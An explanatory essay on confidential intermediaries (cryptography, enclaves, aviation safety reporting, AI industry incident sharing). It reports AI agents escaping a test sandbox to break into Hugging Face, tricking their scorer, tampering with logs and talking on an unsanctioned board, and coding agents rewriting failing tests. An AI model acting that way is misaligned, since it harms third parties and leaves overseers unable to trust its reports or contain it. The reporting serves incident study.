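# AI systems as confidential intermediaries between rivals

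## What a confidential intermediary is and what it must guarantee

A confidential intermediary is a person, body or machine that receives secrets from several parties and releases only the kind of answer they agreed on beforehand. Auditors and arms inspectors have long done this kind of work. More recently, researchers have proposed giving the job to an AI system that runs in secure hardware, reads everything, reports the agreed answer and keeps nothing else. The idea matters most for rivals, who often hold information that would be more valuable if pooled but have good reasons not to share it.

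Suppose three AI companies each sell a coding agent, and each suspects that its agent quietly rewrites failing tests when it cannot fix the program. A company that sees only its own agent do this may blame a quirk of its training. If all three see it, the cause is probably something the agents have in common, and it would make sense to look for it together. Comparing logs could show whether the agents share the fault. But the logs also contain customers' code, hints about how each company trains its agents, and a record of failures that competitors could use in their sales pitches. So no company shows its logs to the others, and each keeps investigating alone.

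### Why secrets stay unpooled

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1962) described a basic difficulty in trading information, known as Arrow's disclosure paradox. A buyer does not know what information is worth until he has it, and by then "he has in effect acquired it without cost". Suppose one of the three companies found the cause of the fault and offered to sell that information. If the others could not see it first, they would have only the seller's word for its value, but once they had seen it, they would no longer need to pay. Arrow expected such buyers to rely on what similar information had been worth in the past, which would underprice the most valuable findings.

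Arrow allowed for one solution, in which the seller keeps a legal right over any use of the information, so the buyer can safely inspect it before paying. He doubted that the law could do this well, because it is hard to say where one item of information ends and a similar one begins, and because using information tends to reveal it. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) points out that non-disclosure agreements require costly monitoring, and then a lawsuit after the damage is done.

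Price is only part of the problem for the three companies. They might well swap their findings for free if they could be sure how the others would use them. Schlegel and Sun treat both as a single problem, that a party cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it has learned. People cannot forget on purpose, so standard game theory assumes that players remember everything they have seen. In their example, an agent in Moscow wants to sell the KGB a list of names. The KGB will not pay until it has verified the list, but once it has read the list it no longer needs to pay. Software could avoid this problem, because a buyer could send a program to inspect the list, take a single verdict from it, and then delete the program and everything it read. The seller would need a way to check that the deletion happens, and most of the technology described below exists to provide such checks.

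### The ideal

In general terms, n parties hold secrets x1, x2, …, xn. They agree on a function F, which is a rule that turns the secrets into an answer, and they want to learn

y = F(x1, x2, …, xn)

and nothing else. For the three companies, each x is a set of logs, and F might give "yes" if at least two sets show the fault and "no" otherwise.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) splits the ideal into two requirements. The answer must be correct, meaning that y equals F of the secrets, and the process must be private, meaning that no party learns anything about another's secret. Taken literally, the privacy requirement is too strong, because y itself usually reveals something about the secrets. The workable version is that no party learns more than it could deduce from y and its own secret.

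Cryptographers make this precise by imagining an incorruptible third party who takes in the secrets, computes F and gives out the result, y. A real method counts as secure if an attacker can do no more harm against it than against this imaginary third party. The definition is strict about the process, but it doesn't stop a party from lying to the third party or drawing conclusions from the answer.

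### Four ways to approach it

*Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982), by the computer scientist Andrew Yao, introduced what became the standard example. Two millionaires, Alice and Bob, want to find out who is richer without revealing anything more about their wealth.

Two rivals could privately give their figures to a trusted third party, an intermediary whose honesty and discretion they take on trust. The security writer Bruce Schneier describes this solution for two people comparing incomes in *AIs as Trusted Third Parties* (2025) and names the drawback: "But now the human knows the data." The intermediary may gossip, take a bribe or receive a court order. Contracts and professional rules reduce that risk but don't remove it. But a person can also weigh messy evidence and ask follow-up questions, which is a large advantage when the secret is a collection of logs rather than a single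 number.

Secure multi-party computation is cryptography that lets several parties compute a result from their secrets without relying on a trusted friend. No party, and no one else, sees another party's inputs. Yao's protocol compares fortunes of one to ten million. Suppose Alice has i million and Bob has j million. Alice publishes a key that anyone can use to scramble a number, and keeps a second key that only she can use to unscramble it.

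1. Bob picks a large random number x and scrambles it with Alice's public key, which gives k. He sends her k − j + 1.
2. Alice unscrambles ten consecutive numbers, starting with the one Bob sent. The j-th result is Bob's x, but all ten look equally random to her, so she cannot tell which it is.
3. She divides each result by a prime number of her choice and keeps the remainders. She leaves the first i remainders alone, adds 1 to each of the others, and sends Bob the prime and the list.
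4. Bob looks at the j-th entry. If it equals the remainder of his x, then j is no greater than i and Alice has at least as much as he does. If not, Bob is richer. He tells Alice the result.

If Alice has six million and Bob four, the fourth entry comes back unaltered, and Bob learns that Alice has at least four million. He can't interpret the other nine entries because he never knew the numbers behind them. The division matters because if Alice had sent the full numbers, Bob could have scrambled each with her public key and found out which ones she had changed.

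Yao showed that suitable protocols exist for any function of this kind and any number of parties, and that they can catch almost all cheating along the way, such as Bob lying in the last step. The obstacle is the amount of computation, which grows with the number of elementary logical operations in F. Later methods, which split each secret into random-looking shares, made sums and averages fast to compute. Using a language model to read logs under cryptography would still be very slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites reported times of hundreds of seconds per token (roughly a word or a piece of one) for running such models this way.

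An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is much faster. It is a part of a computer where the hardware encrypts and isolates the memory. Under the industry's definition, given in the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), unauthorized parties cannot view the data while it is in use, or change the data or the program. Those parties include the operating system, the administrators and the company that owns the machine. Alice and Bob would each send an encrypted figure into the enclave, where a few lines of code compare the two, release one name and erase the rest. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's version slows a language model of 8 billion parameters by less than 7%, and one of 70 billion hardly at all.

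The newest proposal is to let an AI model act as the third party. In the version Shumailov and colleagues describe, Alice and Bob agree on a model, a prompt, and limits on the input (two whole numbers) and the output (the word "first" or "second"). The researchers concede that this is a roundabout way to compare two numbers. A model is worth using when nobody can write F down as a formula. Schneier's example is the question of which of two business plans is the riskier investment. Another such question is whether the parties' logs show the same fault. An enclave is the obvious place to run the model, since otherwise whoever operates it can read the secrets.

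### How to check an enclave from afar

Alice cannot see inside the enclave, and the machine may stand in Bob's building. She relies on attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that says which program is running. The procedure goes like this:

1. Alice sends the machine a fresh random number, known as a nonce.
2. The hardware computes a hash of the program in the enclave. A hash is a short digital fingerprint, and changing a single character of the program produces a different one.
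3. The hardware signs the hash and the nonce together, using a secret key that it protects.
4. Alice checks the result before she sends any secret.

Duddu and He write the signed statement as

σ = Sign(Hash(Code), nonce)

where the signing key is the protected one. Alice's check has three parts, which *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) sets out: the signature must be valid under the chip maker's certificates, the hash must match the program she agreed to, and the nonce must be the one she just sent. Without the nonce, Bob could record a good attestation, swap the program for one that copies Alice's figure, and play the old recording back to her.

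A valid attestation identifies the program, but somebody has to read the code to judge whether it deserves trust. Shumailov and colleagues note that full attestation in practice restricts the parties to open models and open software. Any of the three companies would therefore find it hard to offer its own unpublished model to read everyone's logs.

The scheme also depends on the security of the signing key. The internet standards body IETF warns in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (2023) that attackers who compromise the key, or the factory process that installs it, can forge the evidence. Allen and colleagues add that the design cannot rule out a chip maker working with a spy agency to issue valid attestations for a fake enclave. They also stress that the enclaves now common in data centers resist software attacks but give up much of the protection against attackers with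 physical access. Researchers have already broken some of these enclaves by tapping the memory wiring.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Two further tools deal with the secrets themselves. The first is a commitment, a published hash that doesn't reveal a piece of data but exposes any later change to it. Alice joins her figure to a long random number, hashes the two together and publishes the result. Without the random number, Bob could hash all ten possible fortunes and see which one matches. When Alice later gives the figure and the random number to the intermediary, it recomputes the hash and checks it against the published one. If the three companies each published a commitment to a month of logs before anyone had settled on the question, no company could alter those logs undetected once it knew what the others were looking for. The commitment would not expose changes a company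 had made before publishing it.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. One party, the prover, holds the secret, and another, the verifier, checks the claim. Alice could prove that the figure in her commitment is above five million without revealing the figure. Allen and colleagues describe the same technique for AI. A company commits to its model's weights, the numbers that define the model, and then proves that a certain output came from those weights without showing them. These proofs are slow to compute. Allen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a proof for a network of about 18 million parameters took on the order of a minute on a powerful server, and they say the largest language models are several orders of magnitude beyond what is feasible.

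### The five guarantees

Any confidential intermediary must guarantee five things: the inputs are true, the answer is correct, nothing leaks during the process, the output reveals only a tolerable amount about the inputs, and no one captures the intermediary.

Rivals often have a reason to lie about their inputs, unlike the two people in Schneier's income example, who he assumes both want the true answer. Yao recognized that a protocol can never stop Alice from acting as if she had a different fortune, and can at most make this the only way left to cheat. An enclave has the same limit. Someone else has to vouch for the input, for instance a bank that signs Alice's statement so that the program can check the signature. Even then, as Allen and colleagues observe of data fetched from a website, a machine can confirm where a weather report came from but not that it is raining. The three companies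 are worse placed than Alice, because each writes its own logs, and the one with the worst record has the most to gain by leaving some out.

How well a correct answer can be guaranteed depends on the method. Multi-party computation comes with mathematical proofs, and a short program in an enclave is easy to inspect. A model, however, may misread the logs. Shumailov and colleagues call the guarantees of their approach heuristic and think this is partly unavoidable, because a question in ordinary language does not correspond exactly to any function F. For example, two engineers could disagree over whether an agent that edited a test was cheating or correcting a faulty test. Schneier suggests that each party try the model in its own laboratory until satisfied. That seems sensible, though it does not help much against an input designed to fool the model.

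Secrets can also leak while the machine is working, through unintended signals such as timing or power use, known as side channels. The Confidential Computing Consortium gives the example of a routine that goes through a secret number bit by bit, performing one operation for each 0 and two for each 1. Anyone who can measure the chip's power use can work out the number. A programmer who anticipates this can prevent it by adding a dummy operation for every 0. The intermediary must also erase the data afterwards. In January 2025, Shumailov and colleagues found that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips had no built-in way to guarantee that nothing remained after a computation, so an operator might have to switch the power off and on between uses.

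Output leakage is what a recipient can work out about the secret inputs from the released answer. Cryptography can't prevent it, because it comes from the choice of F, the function being computed. For example, if two companies learn the average of their monthly incident counts, each can work out the other's count. A company that had 40 incidents and sees an average of 55 can calculate that the other had 2 × 55 − 40 = 70. With three companies, each learns only the sum of the other two counts, unless two of them share their counts and recover the third's.

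A yes-or-no answer reveals less, but still reveals something. If a company with clean logs learns that at least two of the three companies have the fault, it knows that both its rivals do. Repeated questions reveal more. If Bob could run the millionaires' protocol repeatedly with invented fortunes, four well-chosen runs would be enough to find Alice's fortune among the ten possibilities. The parties therefore have to agree on which questions each may ask, and how many. They also have to decide how much leakage to accept, since an answer that revealed nothing would be useless.

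Capture means that the intermediary comes to serve one of the parties, its operator, or an outsider while the others still trust it. A bribed auditor is a familiar example. With machines, the captor could be the chip maker, the data center that houses the enclave, or whoever trained the model and hid a weakness in it. Capture is hard to notice because a captured intermediary can keep giving correct answers for years. The three companies would face this problem as soon as they had to decide where to put the machine, because if one company housed it, the other two would have to trust that company's staff not to tamper with the hardware.

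## Pooling incident reports: aviation and the AI companies

American aviation has pooled reports of its mistakes for fifty years, with people as the intermediaries. The practice began after TWA Flight 514 crashed on December 1, 1974. Approaching Dulles Airport near Washington in poor visibility, the crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that investigators then learned another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

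### How NASA handles a report

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, launched a voluntary reporting program the following spring. Pilots had good reason not to confess to the FAA, since it can also fine them and suspend their certificates. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA's admission that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". The FAA therefore asked the space agency NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 with FAA funding.

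Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else involved in flying can send a report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe what happens to it:

1. The report arrives on paper or online. An identification strip carries the reporter's name and contact details, and NASA stamps it with the date and time.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a crime, NASA passes it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA passes it to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes. In both cases the names stay on.
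3. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts whoever can fix it.
4. The analysts group reports of the same event into one record and pick out those that deserve detailed study. They may phone the reporter with questions.
5. NASA returns the strip to the reporter and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything in the text that could identify the reporter or other people involved.
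6. After a final check, the record enters a public database, and NASA destroys the original report.

Once NASA has returned the identification strip to the reporter, it has no record of who wrote the report, so even a court order could not make NASA identify the author. The FAA wrote in 2021 that there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

The FAA protects people who file reports in two ways. It promises not to use the reports in enforcement, except where they concern crimes or accidents. And if it learns of a violation in some other way, a pilot who reported it to NASA can avoid the penalty. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must have had no violations in the previous five years and must have sent the report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it. The returned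 strip proves the date. The immunity covers only the penalty, so the FAA may still make a formal finding that the pilot broke the rules.

It has been enough to attract over 2.3 million reports. NASA received about 400 a month in the early days and now generally gets more than 10,000. It has sent out more than 8,150 alerts, many of them about small things. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. NASA says the reports also contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential conversation during takeoff, landing and other critical phases of flight.

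NASA concedes that it is impossible to know how many crashes all this has prevented. The number of reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is either, because many people never file and some file mainly to protect themselves. NASA also warns in *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify what reporters write. Even honest reporters make mistakes. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures.

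### Pooling flight data through MITRE

Airlines hold those recordings, along with their employees' internal safety reports, and for a long time each airline studied only its own. In October 2007 the FAA and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) to combine them. The records are more sensitive than a single pilot's report of a mistake, since they show how well a company's crews fly over time. The FAA chose MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, to hold and analyze the data. MITRE first had to convince the airlines that it could protect their records and keep them anonymous.

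The airlines sign agreements that limit the use of their data to safety. A board with members from government and industry must authorize each study, MITRE's analysts run it, and the participants get the results. This is close to the ideal in the previous section, since the board agrees on the function F and MITRE computes it. An airline can also compare its own safety record with the group's de-identified average. According to NBAA, a business aviation association, many operators can understand their own risks only by pooling data, because they don't generate enough on their own.

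ASIAS started with seven airlines and now has agreements with more than 220 operators, including helicopter and private ones. In 2015 the members agreed to let analysts combine different kinds of data on the same flight. This made possible a 2021 study of irregularities in the radio beams that guide aircraft to the runway. ASIAS analysis also contributed to a new approach path at Denver, angled three degrees away from the traffic for the neighboring runway to reduce collision alarms.

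ASIAS deserves credit for particular changes, such as the one at Denver, but its share of the overall improvement in US aviation safety is unknown. MITRE writes that people credit ASIAS with dramatic improvements, but the dates don't support the strongest version of that claim. The best-known figure is an 83% drop in the rate of fatal airline accidents. According to ASIAS's own timeline, the industry announced that figure in the fall of 2007, when ASIAS had barely begun. The Flight Safety Foundation gives the period of the drop as 1998 to 2008 and credits an earlier government and industry group, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, from which ASIAS grew.

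Pooling also failed to prevent the worst recent US accident. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people (Axios, *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say*, 2026). *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) presents the NTSB's findings from data collected before the accident. Reporting systems had received more than 18 accounts a year of close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport. In position data from 2018 onward, an airplane and a helicopter passed within 500 feet of each other 5.6 times a month on average. Almost half of the helicopters on the Army helicopter's route had exceeded its altitude limit at least once.

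The warning signs were spread across several systems, and different organizations had access to different ones. The organizations had no standard definition of a close encounter, and ASIAS's first estimate of the number of encounters conflicted with later ones. Helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had set off collision alarms in airliners, and the Army's system contained no near misses. The FAA had data on repeated close encounters but, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, neither analyzed it sufficiently nor acted in time. Better pooling would have helped with some of these problems, but it could not have made the FAA move the helicopter route.

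### The temptation to free ride

Companies in many industries share information about cyberattacks and fraud through information sharing and analysis centers, or ISACs. MITRE operates one for tax fraud. The US tax authority, state revenue departments and companies that file returns for their customers send it data, and MITRE returns anonymized results. MITRE says this has prevented millions of dollars in false refunds, and that a similar partnership in healthcare has saved hundreds of millions. Those are the operator's own figures, and we can't tell from them what the members would have caught by themselves.

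A member of such a center can receive more information than it shares. The economists Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn analyzed this problem in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). In their model, each firm spends money on security until another dollar would no longer pay for itself. When firms share what they learn, each spends less because it benefits from the others' spending. Overall security may go up or down, but each firm can reach its old level of security for less. But each would also like to receive information without sharing any.

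A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose two firms would each spend $10 million on security if they worked alone, and that when a firm shares its findings, half the value of its spending reaches the other. If both share, each can spend x such that

x + 0.5x = 10

which gives about $6.7 million each. Now suppose one firm stops sharing but still receives. The other firm gets nothing, so it goes back to spending $10 million. Half the value of that reaches the firm that stopped, which now needs to spend only $5 million. It has saved $1.7 million by withholding, and the other firm has the same incentive. If both stop, they are back at $10 million each.

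Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn conclude that sharing needs an incentive. Pilots have one because they get immunity only if they file a report. The incentive is less obvious for ISACs or AI companies. A confidential intermediary removes one deterrent to sharing, the risk that rivals will misuse the information, but a company still benefits more from keeping its findings to itself if the others continue to share.

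### What the AI companies have agreed to share

The main existing channel belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. As the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains, it covers three kinds of information:

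- flaws in models, such as ways to get around their safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in developing biological weapons, in cyberattacks or in acting autonomously

Members may use what they receive only for safety or security, and only for purposes on an agreed list, such as improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents. The agreement doesn't cover more general AI risks or require anyone to report an incident. It is debatable whether it would cover the coding agents in the previous section, which quietly rewrite failing tests. The Forum's definition includes weaknesses that compromise a model's "intended functionality", but its examples of flaws are all ways of attacking a model or getting past its safeguards.

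*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update from the Frontier Model Forum, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, improved safety protocols and collections of prompts that evade safeguards, but it gives no numbers. A few months earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, had said that the details of how the agreement was implemented and used were unclear. Outsiders still can't tell whether all six members contribute or some mostly receive information, a question the free-rider model raises.

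On August 4, 2026, an alliance of more than 120 organizations led by the chip maker Nvidia proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Its draft principles, listed in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), include confidential reporting of security incidents and near misses, prompt warnings to affected organizations, and independent governance so that no single company controls the findings. A security director quoted in the article expects near misses to be the most valuable part, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. SAFE is meant for learning rather than blame, but it does not change existing legal obligations, so unlike the FAA, it cannot promise leniency.

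On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he cited the airlines as a precedent and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, though two senators had proposed a narrow one for sharing information on loss of control and other serious threats. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a more formal plan. The three companies hope to launch a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, without government oversight.

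The planned Standards Authority is modeled on FINRA, the organization through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would decide how companies should test models before release, how they should report incidents, and which outside auditors are qualified to check them. How it would enforce its rules is still unknown. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order to that effect failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. Critics such as Bill Gates say self-regulation is not enough. If the Authority both collects incident reports and disciplines its members, it will also face the problem the FAA had in 1975, because members will be careful about what they report. It may need a separate organization to collect the reports, as NASA does for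 the FAA.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The incident shows how news of a serious failure passed between companies when most of the schemes above were still plans.

The security company Rescana dates the first escape attempt to July 9 and the break-in to July 11. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and contained it on July 13. On July 16, it publicly reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire attack. According to Secure Blink, another security company, Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents were involved. Rescana reports that OpenAI found matching evidence in its own logs on July 18 and 19. On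 July 21, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

Smith, in *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*, relays a Reuters report that OpenAI took several days to make the connection. OpenAI replied that the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. OpenAI also did not say in its own statement when its security team first noticed something wrong.

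OpenAI then contributed to a 23-page report that Hugging Face published in late July, according to Fortune (2026). The agents had also found a previously unknown flaw in a product made by the software company JFrog, and Willison (2026) describes the fixes that JFrog released after working with OpenAI. The knowledge thus spread through public posts and private contacts. Hugging Face is not a member of the Forum.

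In August, outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had used an unsanctioned message board. A shorter summary under the same title (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agents worked for days on tricking the program that scored them and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI could redact the full report, but the researchers state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

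This access was unusually extensive, but it still depended on OpenAI's consent. METR has called for much deeper investigations into why agents misbehave, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

### Why the law did not require a report

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. State officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 18, 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research institute.

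The reason lies in the law's definition of an incident. An incident counts if someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model, and the result is death or bodily injury. It also counts if a catastrophic risk materializes, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The break-in met neither condition. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. The attempts to tamper with logs come closer to meeting this condition, but the deception must also demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a state official could reasonably decide that it did not.

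OpenAI did notify the European Union. GovAI points out that EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor that developers routinely share the lessons with others in the industry. The brief makes seven recommendations for US states and the EU:

1. Require companies to report near misses as well as harm.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations when an incident or near miss is serious enough.
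4. Make it easier to establish whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbor arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

The break-in supports several of these. It happened during a test, and Hugging Face had to publish its first account without knowing who had attacked it. The proposal on near misses is more contentious. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but didn't. The Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary channels generally suit such events better, and warns that companies will share less information with each other if doing so triggers a duty to report to the government. The Forum represents companies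 that would have to report, but the same worry led the FAA to bring in NASA. Aviation combines mandatory reports for certain events with voluntary reports to ASRS for whatever people would otherwise keep quiet. GovAI's safe harbor might achieve something similar.

Without a safe harbor, a company that admits to an incident risks a penalty or a lawsuit. Immunity like aviation's would probably not have covered the break-in itself, since the FAA excludes accidents and this incident had a victim. Such immunity could have covered an earlier, failed attempt by an agent to escape, if there was one and OpenAI had reported it.

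National laws also don't specify how a company in one country would learn from a failure in another. On October 28, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), interested countries would agree on common categories of incident and on what information to share, then test ways to exchange it securely. Wong, too, drew a comparison with aviation, and noted that businesses and governments that use AI see near misses that current rules don't require anyone to report. Starting with the categories is sensible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found no consensus on what counts as an AI incident as of July 2025, and the Washington collision showed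 how much confusion a missing definition can cause.

### What an AI intermediary could take over

Much of the NASA analysts' work is reading and sorting reports, which a language model can also do. It could remove names from a report, categorize it and ask the company follow-up questions before erasing the original. A model could also study every report in detail, whereas NASA does this for only some of its reports. If the model ran in an enclave with attestation, companies could check which program would handle their reports before they sent anything.

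Removing identities would be harder than in aviation, though. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of many thousands. If one of the Forum's six members shares an incident with the others, each recipient can rule itself out and has only five companies to consider. Details of the model or its training could then identify the company. The intermediary might have to release something much vaguer than an ASRS record, perhaps only that at least two companies have seen agents tamper with logs, along with advice on how to detect it.

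Matching incidents across companies looks more promising. NASA's analysts already group reports of the same event, and a model could look for the same kind of failure in records that describe it in different words. The Hugging Face case suggests that matching could also help trace an attack to its source. From July 13, Hugging Face held traces of an unknown attacker while OpenAI held logs of its own agents carrying out the attack. An intermediary with access to both could have compared them immediately and told only those two companies about the match. That would have required OpenAI, and every other developer whose agents might have been responsible, to let the intermediary search its test logs. No company has agreed to that, and few would probably volunteer, given the free-rider problem.

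An AI intermediary would also need support from the law. ASRS works partly because the FAA bound itself by regulation not to use reports against the people who file them. NASA could not have made that promise on the FAA's behalf, and an AI intermediary could not make it for a regulator either. California could still sue a company over an incident it had reported, however secure the enclave. An intermediary also cannot require anyone to report. It could notice a gap in the logs it receives, but only a regulator or a contract could make the company fill it.

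## Joint statistics by cryptography: the Danish beet auction and the Boston pay study

NASA's analysts read pilots' reports, and MITRE's analysts work with the airlines' own records. But rivals who want only a total, an average or a price can compute it without showing their figures to anyone. Danish farmers and Boston employers have both done this using secure multi-party computation.

### Splitting a number into shares

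Suppose three AI companies had 12, 7 and 20 incidents last month and want to know the total without revealing their own counts. They can use additive secret sharing, which splits each count into random-looking pieces called shares. The arithmetic is modulo 100, which keeps only the last two digits of a sum, so 212 becomes 12.

Each company picks two random numbers from 0 to 99 and calculates a third so that the three add up to its own count. It then sends one number to each of three servers run by separate organizations.

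| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 45 | 80 | 87 | 12 |
| Company B | 33 | 51 | 23 | 7 |
| Company C | 64 | 19 | 37 | 20 |
| Published by the server | 42 | 50 | 47 | 39 |

Each server adds up its shares modulo 100 and publishes the result. Server 1 gets 45 + 33 + 64 = 142, so it publishes 42. The three published numbers add up to 139, or 39 modulo 100, which is the true total.

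Server 1's share, 45, reveals nothing about Company A, because 45 would have been just as likely if the company had had no incidents, or 60. The shares on Servers 1 and 2 add up to 25 modulo 100, but the missing share could turn that into any count from 0 to 99. All three servers would have to collude to recover the company's count.

Secret sharing does not prevent output leakage. If A and B tell each other their counts, they can still work out C's from the total, since 39 − 12 − 7 = 20.

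The modulus has to be larger than any possible total. If the companies had 139 incidents between them, the servers would still arrive at 39. Lapets, Jansen and colleagues describe a similar problem in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*. In March 2018, they helped nine Boston companies add up their spending with minority-owned businesses, and one company had a figure above the system's limit of about 4.3 billion. The researchers switched to a larger modulus during the session without seeing anyone's data, though they learned that this company's figure exceeded the limit.

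Addition is fast because each server can work alone. The servers have to exchange messages to multiply two hidden numbers, and they need several rounds of messages to find out which of two numbers is larger.

### The Danish sugar beet auction

An auction needs comparisons as well as sums. In *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues describe an auction that they believe was the first large-scale practical use of the technique. Danisco, Denmark's only sugar beet processor, bought beets from several thousand farmers under contracts that the farmers could trade among themselves. After the EU drastically cut its support for beet production, the contracts urgently needed to move to the farms that could make the most of them, and the industry wanted a national market for trading them.

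It chose a double auction. Each farmer states how much he would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices. If farmer i would buy x_ij tons at price j, and would sell y_ij tons, the total demand and supply at that price are

d_j = x_1j + x_2j + … and s_j = y_1j + y_2j + …

The auctioneer looks for the price at which d_j and s_j are closest, and everyone trades at that price.

Finding an auctioneer was difficult. Bids show how productive a farm is, and farmers feared that Danisco would use this when renegotiating their contracts. Danisco would not let the growers' association, DKS, run the auction alone, because some farmers had pledged their contracts as collateral for debts to Danisco. A consultancy would have been expensive, and the two sides would still have had to agree on its security rules. In the end, Danisco, DKS and the researchers' project, SIMAP, each ran one of the auction's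 three servers.

The servers used a form of secret sharing in which each share is a point on a random straight line. To hide the number 12, a farmer's computer might choose the line 12 + 5s and send each of the three servers one of its values at s = 1, 2 and 3, which are 17, 22 and 27. A single point is compatible with any secret, but any two servers could have colluded to work out the line from their points and read every bid. The advantage of this scheme was that the servers could multiply and compare hidden numbers efficiently.

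The auction went as follows:

1. Farmers entered their bids on a web page. A program on each farmer's computer split the bid into shares, encrypted them for the three servers and sent them to a database.
2. On January 14, 2008, a representative of each organization inserted a USB stick holding its secret key and typed in a password. The servers then decrypted their shares.
3. The servers added up supply and demand at each price, still in the form of shares.
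4. They compared the two at the middle price. If demand was larger, the right price had to be higher, so they could discard the lower half of the list. They repeated this about 12 times, which is enough for 4,000 prices.
5. They revealed the final price and the amount that each farmer would trade at it.

The servers could safely reveal the result of each comparison along the way, because anyone who knows the final price can work out those results.

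The auction involved 1,229 farmers, and about 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands. The computation took about thirty minutes, according to *Trading sugar beet quotas* in ERCIM News. Talviste (2015) explains in *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation* that most of that time went into decrypting the shares.

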